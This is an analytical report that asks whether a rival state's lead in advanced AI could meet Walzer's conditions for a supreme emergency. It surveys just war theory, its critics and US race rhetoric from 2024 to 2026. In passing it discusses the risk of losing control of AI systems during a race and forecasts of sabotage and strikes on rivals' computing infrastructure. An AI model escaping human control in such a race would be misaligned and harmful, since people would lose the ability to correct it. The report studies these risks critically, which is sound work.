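# Whether a rival state's lead in advanced AI meets the criteria for a supreme emergency

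## What is a supreme emergency?

In the ethics of war, a supreme emergency is a danger to a political community (a people with shared institutions and a way of life handed down between generations) so close and so terrible that the community's leaders may break moral rules that otherwise bind them in war. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the idea its standard form in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He was mainly concerned with the rule against deliberately killing enemy civilians. Since 2024, officials, company heads and commentators have described the prospect of China leading in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in terms that suggest such an emergency. Whether the description fits depends on what Walzer's conditions require and on whether he is right that meeting them changes what a state may do, which many philosophers deny.

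### Britain, 1940 to 1942

Walzer traces the phrase "supreme emergency" to a memorandum Winston Churchill wrote in the early months of the Second World War. Churchill was then the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, and he wanted to mine the coastal waters of neutral Norway to cut off the Swedish iron ore that supplied German industry. British ships laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany invaded Norway the next day. Walzer later built his own standard from Churchill's term, but he judged that this first use did not meet it, because the Allied armies had yet to fight a battle, the British still had full confidence in their navy, and violating Norway's neutrality was "only a piece of expediency".

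For him the real emergency began a few months later, with the defeat of France, and lasted for two years in which "Hitler's armies were everywhere triumphant". Britain feared a defeat that would have left most of Europe under a regime bent on exterminating some peoples and enslaving others, and it had almost no means of striking back. Its only offensive weapon was Bomber Command, the bombing arm of the Royal Air Force (RAF), and it was a poor one. The planes could operate effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of them managed to attack their target, and that only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of it. The bombers could not reasonably hope to hit anything smaller than a fairly large city.

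So the government changed what its bombers aimed at. A directive of June 1940 had forbidden indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command received orders simply to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 it was under orders to aim at "built-up areas" and not at dockyards or aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, argued that year that bombing working-class housing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. The purpose was to break civilian morale. Over the whole war, by Walzer's figures, the policy killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000.

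Walzer gives little weight to the reasons Churchill gave in public, which were reprisal for the Blitz and a popular wish for revenge. A 1941 poll found that demand for reprisal raids was strongest in rural northern counties that German bombs had barely touched, while only 45 per cent of people in central London wanted them. Walzer takes the military argument seriously. If the chance of ever defeating Germany would have fallen radically without the bombing of cities, he thinks the decision to bomb was easier to justify the more certain a German victory looked. He admits that he has no clear idea what the probabilities were.

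Accounts differ on when this justification ended. Walzer puts the end in the summer of 1942. He cites Churchill, who wrote that July that bombing had been Britain's answer when it fought alone, but that Russian successes and American manpower and munitions had since "rendered other possibilities open". Walzer's date marks when another way of winning came into view, rather than when Britain gained its allies, since the Soviet Union had by then been at war with Germany for a year and the United States for seven months. The raids continued up to the destruction of Dresden in 1945, and Walzer holds that the great majority of the civilians they killed died without moral justification.

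### The rule that the bombing broke

Just war theory, the tradition in which Walzer writes, distinguishes two sets of limits. Limits on going to war (*jus ad bellum*) concern whether a state may fight at all, which depends on whether it has a just cause such as self-defence, has tried everything else, and has a reasonable hope of success. Limits on conduct in war (*jus in bello*) concern how it fights. A state can meet either set of limits while violating the other.

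The central limit on conduct in war is that nobody may target civilians. This limit is usually grounded in every human being's right not to be killed, which soldiers waive or forfeit by taking part in the fighting and civilians keep. Under the doctrine of double effect, an attack on a military target can still be permissible even though the attackers foresee that it will kill civilians, provided that they do not intend those deaths and that the harm is not out of proportion to the good. Walzer adds a stricter requirement that soldiers accept some risk to themselves to spare civilians. No version of the doctrine could justify city bombing. Civilian deaths could hardly count as a side effect of destroying a factory when, as Walzer remarks, the bombers aimed so badly that the factory could be expected to survive.

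The supreme emergency exemption frees a state that is already fighting a just war from the limits on how it may fight. The United States and China are not at war, and a state that has not been attacked must first meet Walzer's separate test for striking first. Applying the doctrine to a rival's progress in AI therefore stretches it, though perhaps not so far that it cannot apply.

### The conditions

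The danger must be close and pressing (the imminence condition) and "of an unusual and horrifying kind" (the severity condition). Walzer insists on both because people at war can rarely agree on how serious their danger is, and so they tend to argue from its closeness alone. His example is Stanley Baldwin, the British politician, who wrote in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that everything depends on what defeat would bring. It might be a small loss of territory, a loss of face for the leaders, heavy indemnities, a reconstruction of the political system, the surrender of national independence, or the exile or murder of millions. A state's back can be to the wall in every one of these cases. Walzer plainly does not think they all count as supreme emergencies, but he never says where on the list the line falls.

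In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Bellamy (2004) finds two requirements for imminence in Walzer's text. The danger must be present and real, so fear of a future danger is not enough, and it must be so pressing that leaders have no alternative left.

Walzer uses Nazism as the standard for how severe the threat must be. He describes it as a practice of domination so murderous, and so degrading even to survivors, that the consequences of its victory were beyond calculation. Imperial Japan fought an aggressive war and committed atrocities, but he thinks it never posed such a threat to peace and freedom, and he condemns the bombing of Hiroshima. He accepts, "though not without hesitation and worry", that a threat to enslave or exterminate a single nation would be enough, because he holds that the survival and freedom of political communities are the highest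 values of international society.

Walzer restated the doctrine in *Emergency ethics* (1988), a lecture he gave at the US Air Force Academy that November. He held that a supreme emergency exists when a community's survival and its deepest values are both in imminent danger. He reasoned that a political community joins the living to the dead and to those not yet born, and that leaders may do terrible things to protect this "ongoingness", but not to protect the community's present borders, form of government, prestige or honour. On its face, a state that merely stops being the most powerful one does not meet this test.

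Walzer's descriptions of the threshold vary, as Primoratz (2011) shows in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*. The highest is a threat to morality itself. Below that are an age of barbarism for many peoples and the extermination or enslavement of one people. The lowest is a threat to the "survival and freedom" of a political community. Primoratz rejects the highest as unintelligible, since even in the Nazi and Soviet camps both inmates and guards went on thinking in moral terms. He rejects the lowest as ambiguous. If it means only that a state loses its independence, he says, the loss is deplorable but comes nowhere near justifying the wholesale killing of civilians. He would keep the exemption for two "moral disasters", the extermination of a people and its violent expulsion from its land. An argument about AI could meet Walzer's lowest threshold and none of the higher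 ones, so its success may depend on which description it uses.

Primoratz also makes explicit a third requirement, necessity, which holds that the forbidden measure must be the only way to avert the danger. Walzer does not list necessity as a criterion, but he relies on it when he writes that even the gravest threat permits no attack on the innocent "so long as other means of fighting and winning are available". This is why Britain's justification lapsed in 1942, while Hitler was still in power. The two disagree about how sure a leader must be. Walzer lets the leader "wager" a certain crime against an immeasurable evil after studying the case as closely as possible, while Primoratz requires very strong reasons to believe that the measure will work and that nothing else will.

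One case in Walzer's chapter is closer to the present subject than the bombing is. The scientists who urged President Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb, many of them refugees from Europe, feared that Germany would build one first. Walzer treats this as a supreme emergency of their own. In November 1944 they learned that German scientists had made little progress, which ended the emergency, but the programme continued. Albert Einstein later said that, had he known, he "would never have lifted a finger." The scientists' fear was sincere, and the danger would have met any standard of severity if it had been real. But they had overestimated Germany's progress, and by the time anyone could correct the mistake, the weapon was nearly finished and controlled by people with other purposes.

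Walzer's examples all involve an enemy, but the doctrine may not need one. Its conditions don't mention hostile intent, and if the survival of a community is what matters, a plague or an asteroid could end it as surely as an army. Suppose a lethal new disease has broken out in one district, and the only way to save the nation is to seal the district by force and let many of its inhabitants die. The inhabitants endanger others but have done nothing wrong, and the imminence, severity and necessity conditions could all hold. Some people will see this as a natural extension of the doctrine, while others will see a reason to distrust it, because the same reasoning would permit a community to cause more deaths among outsiders than it has members to save. The question matters in practice for AI because a state could build a dangerous system without wishing anyone harm.

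### Right, and guilty all the same

Walzer says that a leader who orders the raid when the conditions hold does what he ought to do, but also commits a crime and must bear the guilt for it.

This sounds like a contradiction, but Walzer's point is that the victims keep their rights. In an emergency leaders override rights that remain "in full force", and they are guilty for doing so. He refuses to make the decision easier by arguing that German civilians had lost some of their protection by supporting Hitler or paying his taxes. He asks the reader to imagine that the only way to beat Germany had been to slaughter the inhabitants of French cities. Everyone would find that harder to accept, yet French and German civilians have the same standing. Walzer sees the same structure in politics generally, where it is known as the problem of dirty hands. Nobody governs for long without sometimes having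 to do wrong for the common good, and citizens should want leaders who will do it and who know that it was wrong. Walzer's theory makes some sense of the British government's otherwise shabby refusal after the war to honour Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command.

Primoratz thinks Walzer's account need not seem paradoxical. A true moral dilemma has no right answer, because the two wrongs weigh the same. In a supreme emergency as Walzer describes it, one requirement outweighs the other, so the right answer is to act on the weightier one. The leader should still regret violating the other requirement, because it was real. Conflicts with this structure are common in ordinary life, though they rarely involve killing thousands of people.

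Walzer's view differs from consequentialism, which judges every act by its results. A consequentialist needs no special doctrine for emergencies, because killing some civilians is right whenever it will save a larger number of people. Walzer sets a threshold. The rights of civilians settle the matter until that threshold is crossed, and only then can consequences prevail. (Philosophers call this threshold deontology, deontology being the kind of ethics that starts from duties and rights.) The later years of the bombing show the difference. Harris and others argued that destroying cities would end the war sooner and result in fewer deaths overall. Walzer doubts this, but he also says that it would not have justified the bombing even if it were true, because by then Britain was no longer facing disaster. He calls killing 278,966 civilians, a number he makes up, to spare an unknown and probably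 larger number of people a "fantastic, godlike, frightening, and horrendous act".

The location of any threshold is hard to defend, because if a great enough disaster can outweigh a right, it is hard to say why a slightly smaller one cannot. Walzer does not really have an answer. He notes that ordinary morality does not let an individual kill a bystander to save his own life, and he tries to explain why a nation should be different. He suggests that the difference may be the number of lives at stake, but drops the idea because it would give large nations more licence than small ones. He ends by saying that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where entire peoples are enslaved or massacred is "literally unbearable". I would call that a conviction more than an argument, though many readers will share it.

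### An excuse, or no exemption at all

Brian Orend, who wrote a book on Walzer's ethics of war, accepts that states in a supreme emergency will kill civilians, but denies that they are ever right to do so. He relies on the criminal law distinction between a justified act, which was right, and an excused act, which was wrong but done in circumstances that reduce or remove the blame. For Orend, a state in a supreme emergency has only wrong options, and the instinct to survive takes over. Primoratz quotes his analogy of a man under attack by a would-be murderer who uses a bystander as a shield. The man looks like a coward, but on reflection people might excuse him if terror drove him to act more from animal instinct than from choice.

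Governments do not decide to kill civilians in a state of terror, as Primoratz points out. Committees discuss the option, compare it with alternatives and take advice. The record of the British decision, much of it in Churchill's own writings, shows people deliberating. Colleagues would exclude a minister who was too terrified to deliberate. The objection is stronger against anyone who argues in advance that a rival's lead in AI would release a state from the usual limits. Duress can excuse what frightened people have done, but nobody can plan to rely on that excuse, so the argument has to show that breaking the limits would be justified.

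Other critics allow no exemption. C. A. J. Coady asks why states should have this licence when insurgent movements, or even large corporations and desperate individuals, do not. If Walzer extends it to them, it is no longer rare, and its rarity was most of what made it plausible. Coady would rather abolish it for everyone. Stephen Nathanson objects that frightened people will always think they qualify. He observes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans would have thought "supreme emergency" described their situation, although it fell far short of Walzer's standard. He adds that Britain in 1940 did not face extermination or enslavement either. Primoratz agrees with him about Britain but keeps the exemption, which leaves the doctrine without an undisputed example.

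Bellamy objects partly on principle that Walzer bases the protection of civilians on rights that no calculation of benefits may override, and then lets such a calculation override them. His more interesting objections are historical and strategic. British air commanders had favoured attacks on civilian morale since 1918, so when the crisis came they had a force built for little else. In his view, the RAF had itself created the choice between bombing cities and doing nothing. He points to John Slessor, an RAF officer who argued in the early 1930s for using aircraft against an enemy army's supply lines. He also notes that German war production more than tripled between February 1942 and July 1944 despite the bombing.

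This is good evidence that the British bombing failed the necessity condition, but weaker evidence that no measure could ever meet it. Slessor's plan was to support British troops in a land war in Europe, and after the fall of France there was no such front. The argument that the RAF should have prepared differently for twenty years doesn't help a leader who has to use the force he has. Bellamy's own alternative would also permit almost any number of unintended civilian deaths in a supreme emergency, as long as the attackers aim at military targets that are important enough. He concedes that he cannot prove it would kill fewer people.

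Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer's doctrine as "tightly cabined" and consistent with the rest of his thought, particularly the value he places on political community and his doubts about what abstract philosophy can settle. Primoratz answers the fear of a slippery slope by arguing that one would have to tell a people facing extermination to accept it because saving themselves would set a bad precedent. Abuse is still a worry. Bellamy notes that Serbian leaders in the 1990s could have claimed a supreme emergency in Bosnia and Kosovo, and Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether the idea is neutral, so that an enemy might use it too. If an American government can invoke it over a Chinese lead in AI, a Chinese government can presumably do the same over an American lead.

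A state needs to claim that a rival's lead in AI is a supreme emergency only if it wants to do something otherwise forbidden. If Coady, Nathanson and Bellamy are right, no emergency can permit the deliberate killing of civilians, so an appeal to Walzer's exemption fails whatever the facts about AI. If Orend is right, a supreme emergency could at most excuse such killing afterwards. Facts about AI can settle whether a state may break the rule only if Walzer's exemption exists and a state that meets its conditions may use it, which this report assumes for the sake of argument.

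## Who says a rival's AI lead would be an emergency, and what do they claim?

None of the best-known advocates of an American race for advanced AI appears to have used Walzer's phrase "supreme emergency". Their language of survival, national security imperatives and a new Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb) readily suggests an emergency, but the claim that a Chinese lead would release the United States from moral limits is a reconstruction. Most of its parts come from documents written to argue for other things, such as money, tighter security or lighter regulation, and one part has no source.

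### The calls, 2024 to 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the fullest account in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays with a chapter on why "the free world must prevail". He fears that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) will be the first to control superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual work. He pictures billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and thinks they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

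He compares such a lead to the American-led coalition's in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition was twenty or thirty years ahead in technology, and it destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. He also thinks nuclear weapons would not save the side that was behind, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its submarines and missile launchers before it fired.

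A dictator with this power could impose his will on other countries. At home he could replace soldiers and police officers with machines that never disobey. That would remove the risk of a coup or popular revolt and might make his rule permanent. Aschenbrenner writes that the "very survival" of the free world is at stake, which is a threat on the scale of Walzer's supreme emergency. He also admits that he does not know the CCP's intentions, and that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence.

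He also worries about self-destruction, which could happen without anyone's malice. In a close race, he argues, each side would skip safety work for fear of the other. Either could then lose control of its own systems, or new weapons of mass destruction could spread to terrorists and smaller states. The United States could slow down at the critical moment if it had a two-year lead, but not if its lead were only two months.

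He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, around 2027, and warned that American companies were on course to leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. He wanted the companies to lock down their laboratories, build their largest computing clusters in the United States rather than in dictatorships, and work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Once it was clear that America would win, it would promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for limits on dangerous AI. These requests are modest, although the chapter opens with Churchill on the perpetual history of war. The period he gave for the leaks ended in June 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell what spies have taken, but three months later President Trump was still claiming that America led.

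Five months after Aschenbrenner, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked for more than he had, with less argument to support it. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on China. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission also wanted long-term contracts for AI and data centre companies, and a "DX rating" for the project, the highest priority in the system that makes American suppliers fill defence orders ahead of others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. It defines AGI as systems that surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", an unusually demanding definition that is close to what Aschenbrenner means by superintelligence.

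The danger they described is much smaller than his. They warned that the country that leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour, and that China's progress threatens American economic and military leadership and may weaken deterrence in the Pacific. They gave no date for AGI. Their key findings on AI mention Chinese work on autonomous military vehicles, data processing and "cognitive warfare", but not a Chinese attempt to build AGI. They also didn't explain why a normal research budget would not be enough.

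The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". Trump wrote in it that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed the introduction, called victory imperative but set no date by which America would have lost. They expected the winner to set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. They asked for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and power plants, more exports of American AI and stricter enforcement of the controls on chip sales. They also wanted intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign AI projects that might matter for national security.

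Their own comparison was with the space race, but Walzer's exemption does not cover a loss of prestige. If Soviet cosmonauts had reached the Moon first, the United States would have been humiliated and perhaps put at a military disadvantage, though Americans would still have governed themselves.

Many of these officials did not share Aschenbrenner's reason for urgency either. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) noted that the plan contains no reference to AGI. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan at the White House until that August, told TIME that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly designs better AI, was "overblown and unlikely to happen". Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, said in January 2025 that Americans should find it unacceptable for China to outcompete them and reap the benefits, a view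 one could also hold about semiconductors or aircraft.

Democrats had also treated AI as a race. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he had started planning exercises on the arrival of AGI, in which officials played out American and Chinese moves against each other. He wanted the United States to win so that it could make the technology work for people. But he also took seriously the chance of losing control of AI, and he saw no conflict between safety and speed.

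In November 2025, Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) also called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order names no rival state. It gives the Department of Energy 270 days to demonstrate a first version of a computing platform on which scientists can train models and automate experiments, and it repeatedly requires officials to act within the law. The Department of Energy (2025) described the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That is a respectable aim for a research programme, but a government that expected its people to lose their freedom in 2027 would be unlikely to plan on a ten-year timescale.

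Official statements in 2026 are blunter but no more specific. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quotes Trump telling reporters in July that America's goal must be "to dominate the future" and that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his September statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump did not explain what the loser would lose, or when. The paper also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who wrote in August of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Slowing a rival goes further than speeding up one's own work, but export controls already do this, and refusing to sell chips requires no exemption from the laws of war.

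### Does China lead, or might it?

People who talk about "China's lead" conflate three claims: that China leads now, that it is about to overtake the United States, and that it might do so some day. The case for an emergency would be easiest to make if China led now, but none of these writers and officials claims that it does. The commission found in 2024 that the United States led in AI models and total computing power and had an advantage in advanced chips. The government's web summary of *America's AI Action Plan* describes America as the global leader in data centre construction, hardware performance and models. In September 2026 Trump said that "[w]e are leading China, and all others".

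China does lead in building power stations. Aschenbrenner estimated that it had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he expected electricity, not chips, to limit the largest training runs. An advantage in one input may matter a great deal later, but it is not the same as having more capable AI.

Aschenbrenner predicted that China would match the United States on the current course, and he treated China pulling ahead as a further possibility. He expected American companies to stay well ahead by default in algorithms, the methods that make training more efficient, and thought this lead might eventually be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he predicted that the United States would lose this advantage, because Chinese spies could steal the methods from poorly guarded laboratories. China could then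 match American systems by making usable chips with older manufacturing technology, at two or three times the cost for the same performance. It could pull ahead if it stole a finished AI system capable of doing AI research and was willing to take more risks.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, came closest to an unconditional warning. In March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to some of OpenAI's best at a far lower reported cost, he wrote to the White House that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He was asking for lighter regulation. He was also still describing an American lead, and DeepSeek's success shows that a rival can get close, but not that it can get ahead. Sacks made his warning conditional, saying that China would win if the United States hobbled itself with unnecessary regulations. The commission and the Action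 Plan said only that America might lose its position.

People who give these warnings want to prevent the outcome they predict. Someone who says that China will catch up unless laboratories improve their security wants them to do so, and if they do, there is no longer any reason to expect China to catch up. This is a good way to argue for a policy, but it is hard to reconcile with a supreme emergency, because it implies that an ordinary measure would work, and Walzer's exemption applies only when no ordinary measures are left.

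### Four assumptions behind the race

The best short analysis of this way of thinking comes from two philosophers who reject it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define "AGI Racing" as the view that a state, usually the United States, should make getting to AGI first the main aim of its AI policy. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. They find four assumptions behind the view:

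1. It is technically feasible to build AGI, or some similarly powerful AI, soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so great that it could impose its will on all other states.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other state is racing to AGI, or is likely to.

Most of the fear comes from the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that without such an advantage, losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror", because other nations could resist the winner together and perhaps catch up. They doubt that the first state to build AGI would get one. Anyone who speaks of a race but rejects the assumption is worried about ordinary competition, and this may well include an official who thinks an intelligence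 explosion is overblown.

The assumption about the rival's behaviour also looks doubtful. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way, despite talk of one, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". But the assumption allows for a race that has not started yet, and Aschenbrenner relied on this when he argued that the Chinese government would take notice once AI companies' revenues exploded and machines began to write software.

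On the racing view, each state should race whatever its rival does. Suppose each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each state does better by racing, both when its rival holds back (4 against 3) and when its rival races (2 against 0). So both race and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

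Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the table leaves out the risks of the race itself, which include war and loss of control over AI, and that a state's own choice affects whether its rival races. But on the table's numbers, a state that holds back always has something to gain by starting to race, so its rival has reason to fear it even before it starts. A Chinese official who accepted these numbers would have the same reason to fear the United States.

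None of the four assumptions is about permission to do wrong, so a person could accept them all and conclude only that Congress should spend more on computers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat racing as a question of national self-interest. They distinguish this from the claim that a state morally should race, which would require that its victory be much better for the world. The emergency claim differs from both because it concerns what a state may do to other people to avoid losing.

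### From a race to an emergency

One way to tell whether people are making an emergency claim, whatever words they use, is to ask whether the measure they want would need Walzer's exemption to justify it. The commission wanted contracts and priority orders. The Trump administration wanted permits, exports and a computing platform. Aschenbrenner wanted tight security and loyal companies. There may be good objections to all of these measures, but none requires overriding the rights of foreign civilians. Companies and officials have mostly used the race to argue against domestic rules. OpenAI, for instance, opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material because it said they would hurt America's chances against China, but a legislature can change copyright law for far weaker reasons than the survival of a people.

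These sources mostly discuss the use of force as a prediction. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, and will stop it with cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines their argument. Aschenbrenner expected a similar temptation during a limited window, when each side would want to disable the other's computing clusters before falling irreversibly behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war, which a state begins to stop a possible future danger, among the risks of racing. Predicting that frightened states will attack does not justify the attacks, but it does show where a justification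 would be useful, since bombing a power grid would endanger the civilians who depend on it.

If one takes the most alarming statement available on each point and adds what is missing, the emergency argument looks like this:

1. The first state to control superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. (Severity)
2. If that state is China, its government will use the advantage to end the self-government of other peoples, and AI will allow it to make its rule permanent. (Severity)
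3. To lose self-government in this way would be a disaster comparable to the enslavement of a people. (Severity)
4. Superintelligence may be only a few years away, and there is a serious chance that China will build it first. (Imminence)
5. Nobody could reverse the advantage once China had it, so a defence has to come before the harm begins. (Imminence)
6. Faster research, better security, export controls and negotiation will not avert the danger, and some measure that morality otherwise forbids will. (Necessity)
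7. The United States therefore faces a supreme emergency and may take that measure.

Aschenbrenner gives reasons for the premises about decisive advantage, timing and irreversibility. Premise 2 is a flat prediction of how China would behave, but he only cites the regime's record and judges that the risk is too great to run. The comparison with enslavement (premise 3) is an addition to his argument. The argument needs it because a loss of independence alone would meet at most the lowest of Walzer's thresholds. A defender has to explain why permanent rule enforced by machines that never disobey is worse than the conquests from which peoples have eventually recovered.

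Premise 5 implicitly changes the meaning of imminence. In Walzer's example, Britain could see the German army across the Channel. With AI, the harm might still be years off, but the last chance to prevent it is close. The argument needs this change because, by the first premise, a state that waited for unmistakable danger would already have lost.

Nobody in this debate seems to assert premise 6. Aschenbrenner comes close to denying it, because he wrote that the United States has a lead and only has to keep it, and he thought better security and more domestic computing would be enough. The officials were even more confident. To argue that the race is an emergency, an advocate has to share Aschenbrenner's fears, reject his remedies, and identify a forbidden measure that would succeed where those remedies failed. A strike that delayed a Chinese project by six months might not qualify, because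 China could rebuild its data centres and would presumably race in earnest afterwards.

A Chinese strategist could make the same argument against the United States by replacing premise 2 with the American ambition for unchallenged technological dominance and adding Aschenbrenner's hope that the United States will use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". Americans would reply that a democracy can be trusted with such power and the CCP can't. That may be true, but the argument then depends on the comparison of regimes, because the technology threatens both sides equally.

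### Autumn 2026

Some people who had promoted the race have since called for slowing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum record that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and global cooperation. Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) that Altman agreed.

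Neither man had to change his mind about China to do this. Aschenbrenner valued a long lead partly because a country could use some of it to work on safety. But it would be odd to recommend a slower pace while believing that China was about to overtake and that its victory would permanently end free government. Trump's all-caps remarks about winning appeared in the *New York Times* two days after Amodei's essay, so the president, at least, had not given up the older framing.

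Researchers outside the companies have criticised that framing more directly. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could lead to war or to a loss of human control over AI, and that the United States might not win it. They want Washington to work on safety alone and with other countries. The GCSP commentary compares AI with nuclear and cyber threats, which rival powers have contained before.

Some in China also urge caution. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the headline "Better slow than sorry". One scientist does not set government policy, and a state newspaper has its own reasons for presenting China as the responsible power. Still, a government rallying its public for a race to superintelligence would be unlikely to choose that headline.

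Until the autumn, there was little diplomacy between the United States and China to counter the rhetoric about AI. In June, Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between them. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The United States chose that name even though many officials had doubted a year earlier that AI would reach superintelligence quickly. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

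A dialogue is far short of a treaty, and Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties remains. He thought that if a few months' lead were decisive, either side could secretly break an agreement and win before the other caught up. If he is right, talks may fail, and an advocate of the emergency argument could cite that failure in support of premise 6. Negotiation is an alternative that the two governments have only begun to try, and their next exchange is due by November.

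## Do forecasts of AGI within a few years make the danger imminent?

The argument for imminence is that AGI may be only a few years away, and that the chance to stop a rival from winning will pass even sooner. Nobody claims that China is about to attack anyone with superintelligence. Although a few years is soon for a technology, it is a long time for a danger that is supposed to release a state from the rules of war. Whether it is too long depends on why those rules require the danger to be imminent.

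### Why closeness matters

Imminence matters as evidence about the threat, since a disaster next week is no worse than the same disaster in ten years. If an attack is a few hours off, the prediction has little time left to go wrong, so the danger is probably real. The enemy has probably committed itself, since armies have to move before they strike and moving them is expensive. Sanctions, talks or an appeal to the United Nations would also come too late to help.

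The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in 1625 that one may not kill a man who has only formed a plot or is preparing an ambush, unless it is certain that there is no other way to avoid the danger. Delay, he wrote, gives people time to apply remedies and to profit from "many accidental occurrences" (quoted in Schmitt 2003). For example, the plot may leak or the plotters may lose their nerve.

Modern lawyers have not agreed on a definition of imminence. Lubell (2014), in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*, finds two recurring elements in how states and commentators describe it. The threat must be immediate, and it must come from a specific attack that someone is preparing, which excludes general hostility and the mere ability to attack. He also distinguishes imminence from necessity, since an attack can be imminent even if the victim could stop it without force. Whether force can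 be necessary against an attack that is not imminent is much more controversial, and the emergency argument about AI depends on the claim that it can.

These lawyers discuss when a state may strike first, while Walzer's exemption concerns what a state may do to civilians once it is fighting. Their standards still set a minimum for his exemption, because a danger too remote to justify bombing a rival's airfields can hardly justify bombing its cities.

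### From the *Caroline* to the last window

In 1837 about eighty men from British Canada crossed into New York State and seized the *Caroline*, a ship supplying Canadian rebels. They set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Britain called this self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

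Webster was protesting against a raid on his country and had good reason to set a strict standard. Taken literally, his formula would rule out any attack that a government had time to discuss. Walzer cannot mean that by imminence, because his example of a supreme emergency lasted two years and the British government deliberated throughout. The Nuremberg tribunal later used Webster's formula to judge Germany's invasion of Norway in April 1940, which German leaders had defended as a way to forestall an Allied landing. The judges found that no landing had been imminent, and that Germany had at most prevented an Allied occupation at some future date.

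Article 51 of the United Nations Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and some lawyers conclude that a state must wait for the attack before using force. Others think the older right to forestall an imminent attack survived the Charter, and a high-level United Nations panel accepted that right in 2004. As Lubell notes, the panel's example of a threat that is not imminent was a state acquiring the capability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. A rival's AI programme resembles that example more than it resembles an army at the border.

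Two years before the panel reported, the administration of George W. Bush had argued for a looser standard in *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of its 2002 National Security Strategy. It acknowledged that lawyers had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces. But it argued that terrorists and "rogue states" could hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without warning, so the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to its new enemies. It also argued that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

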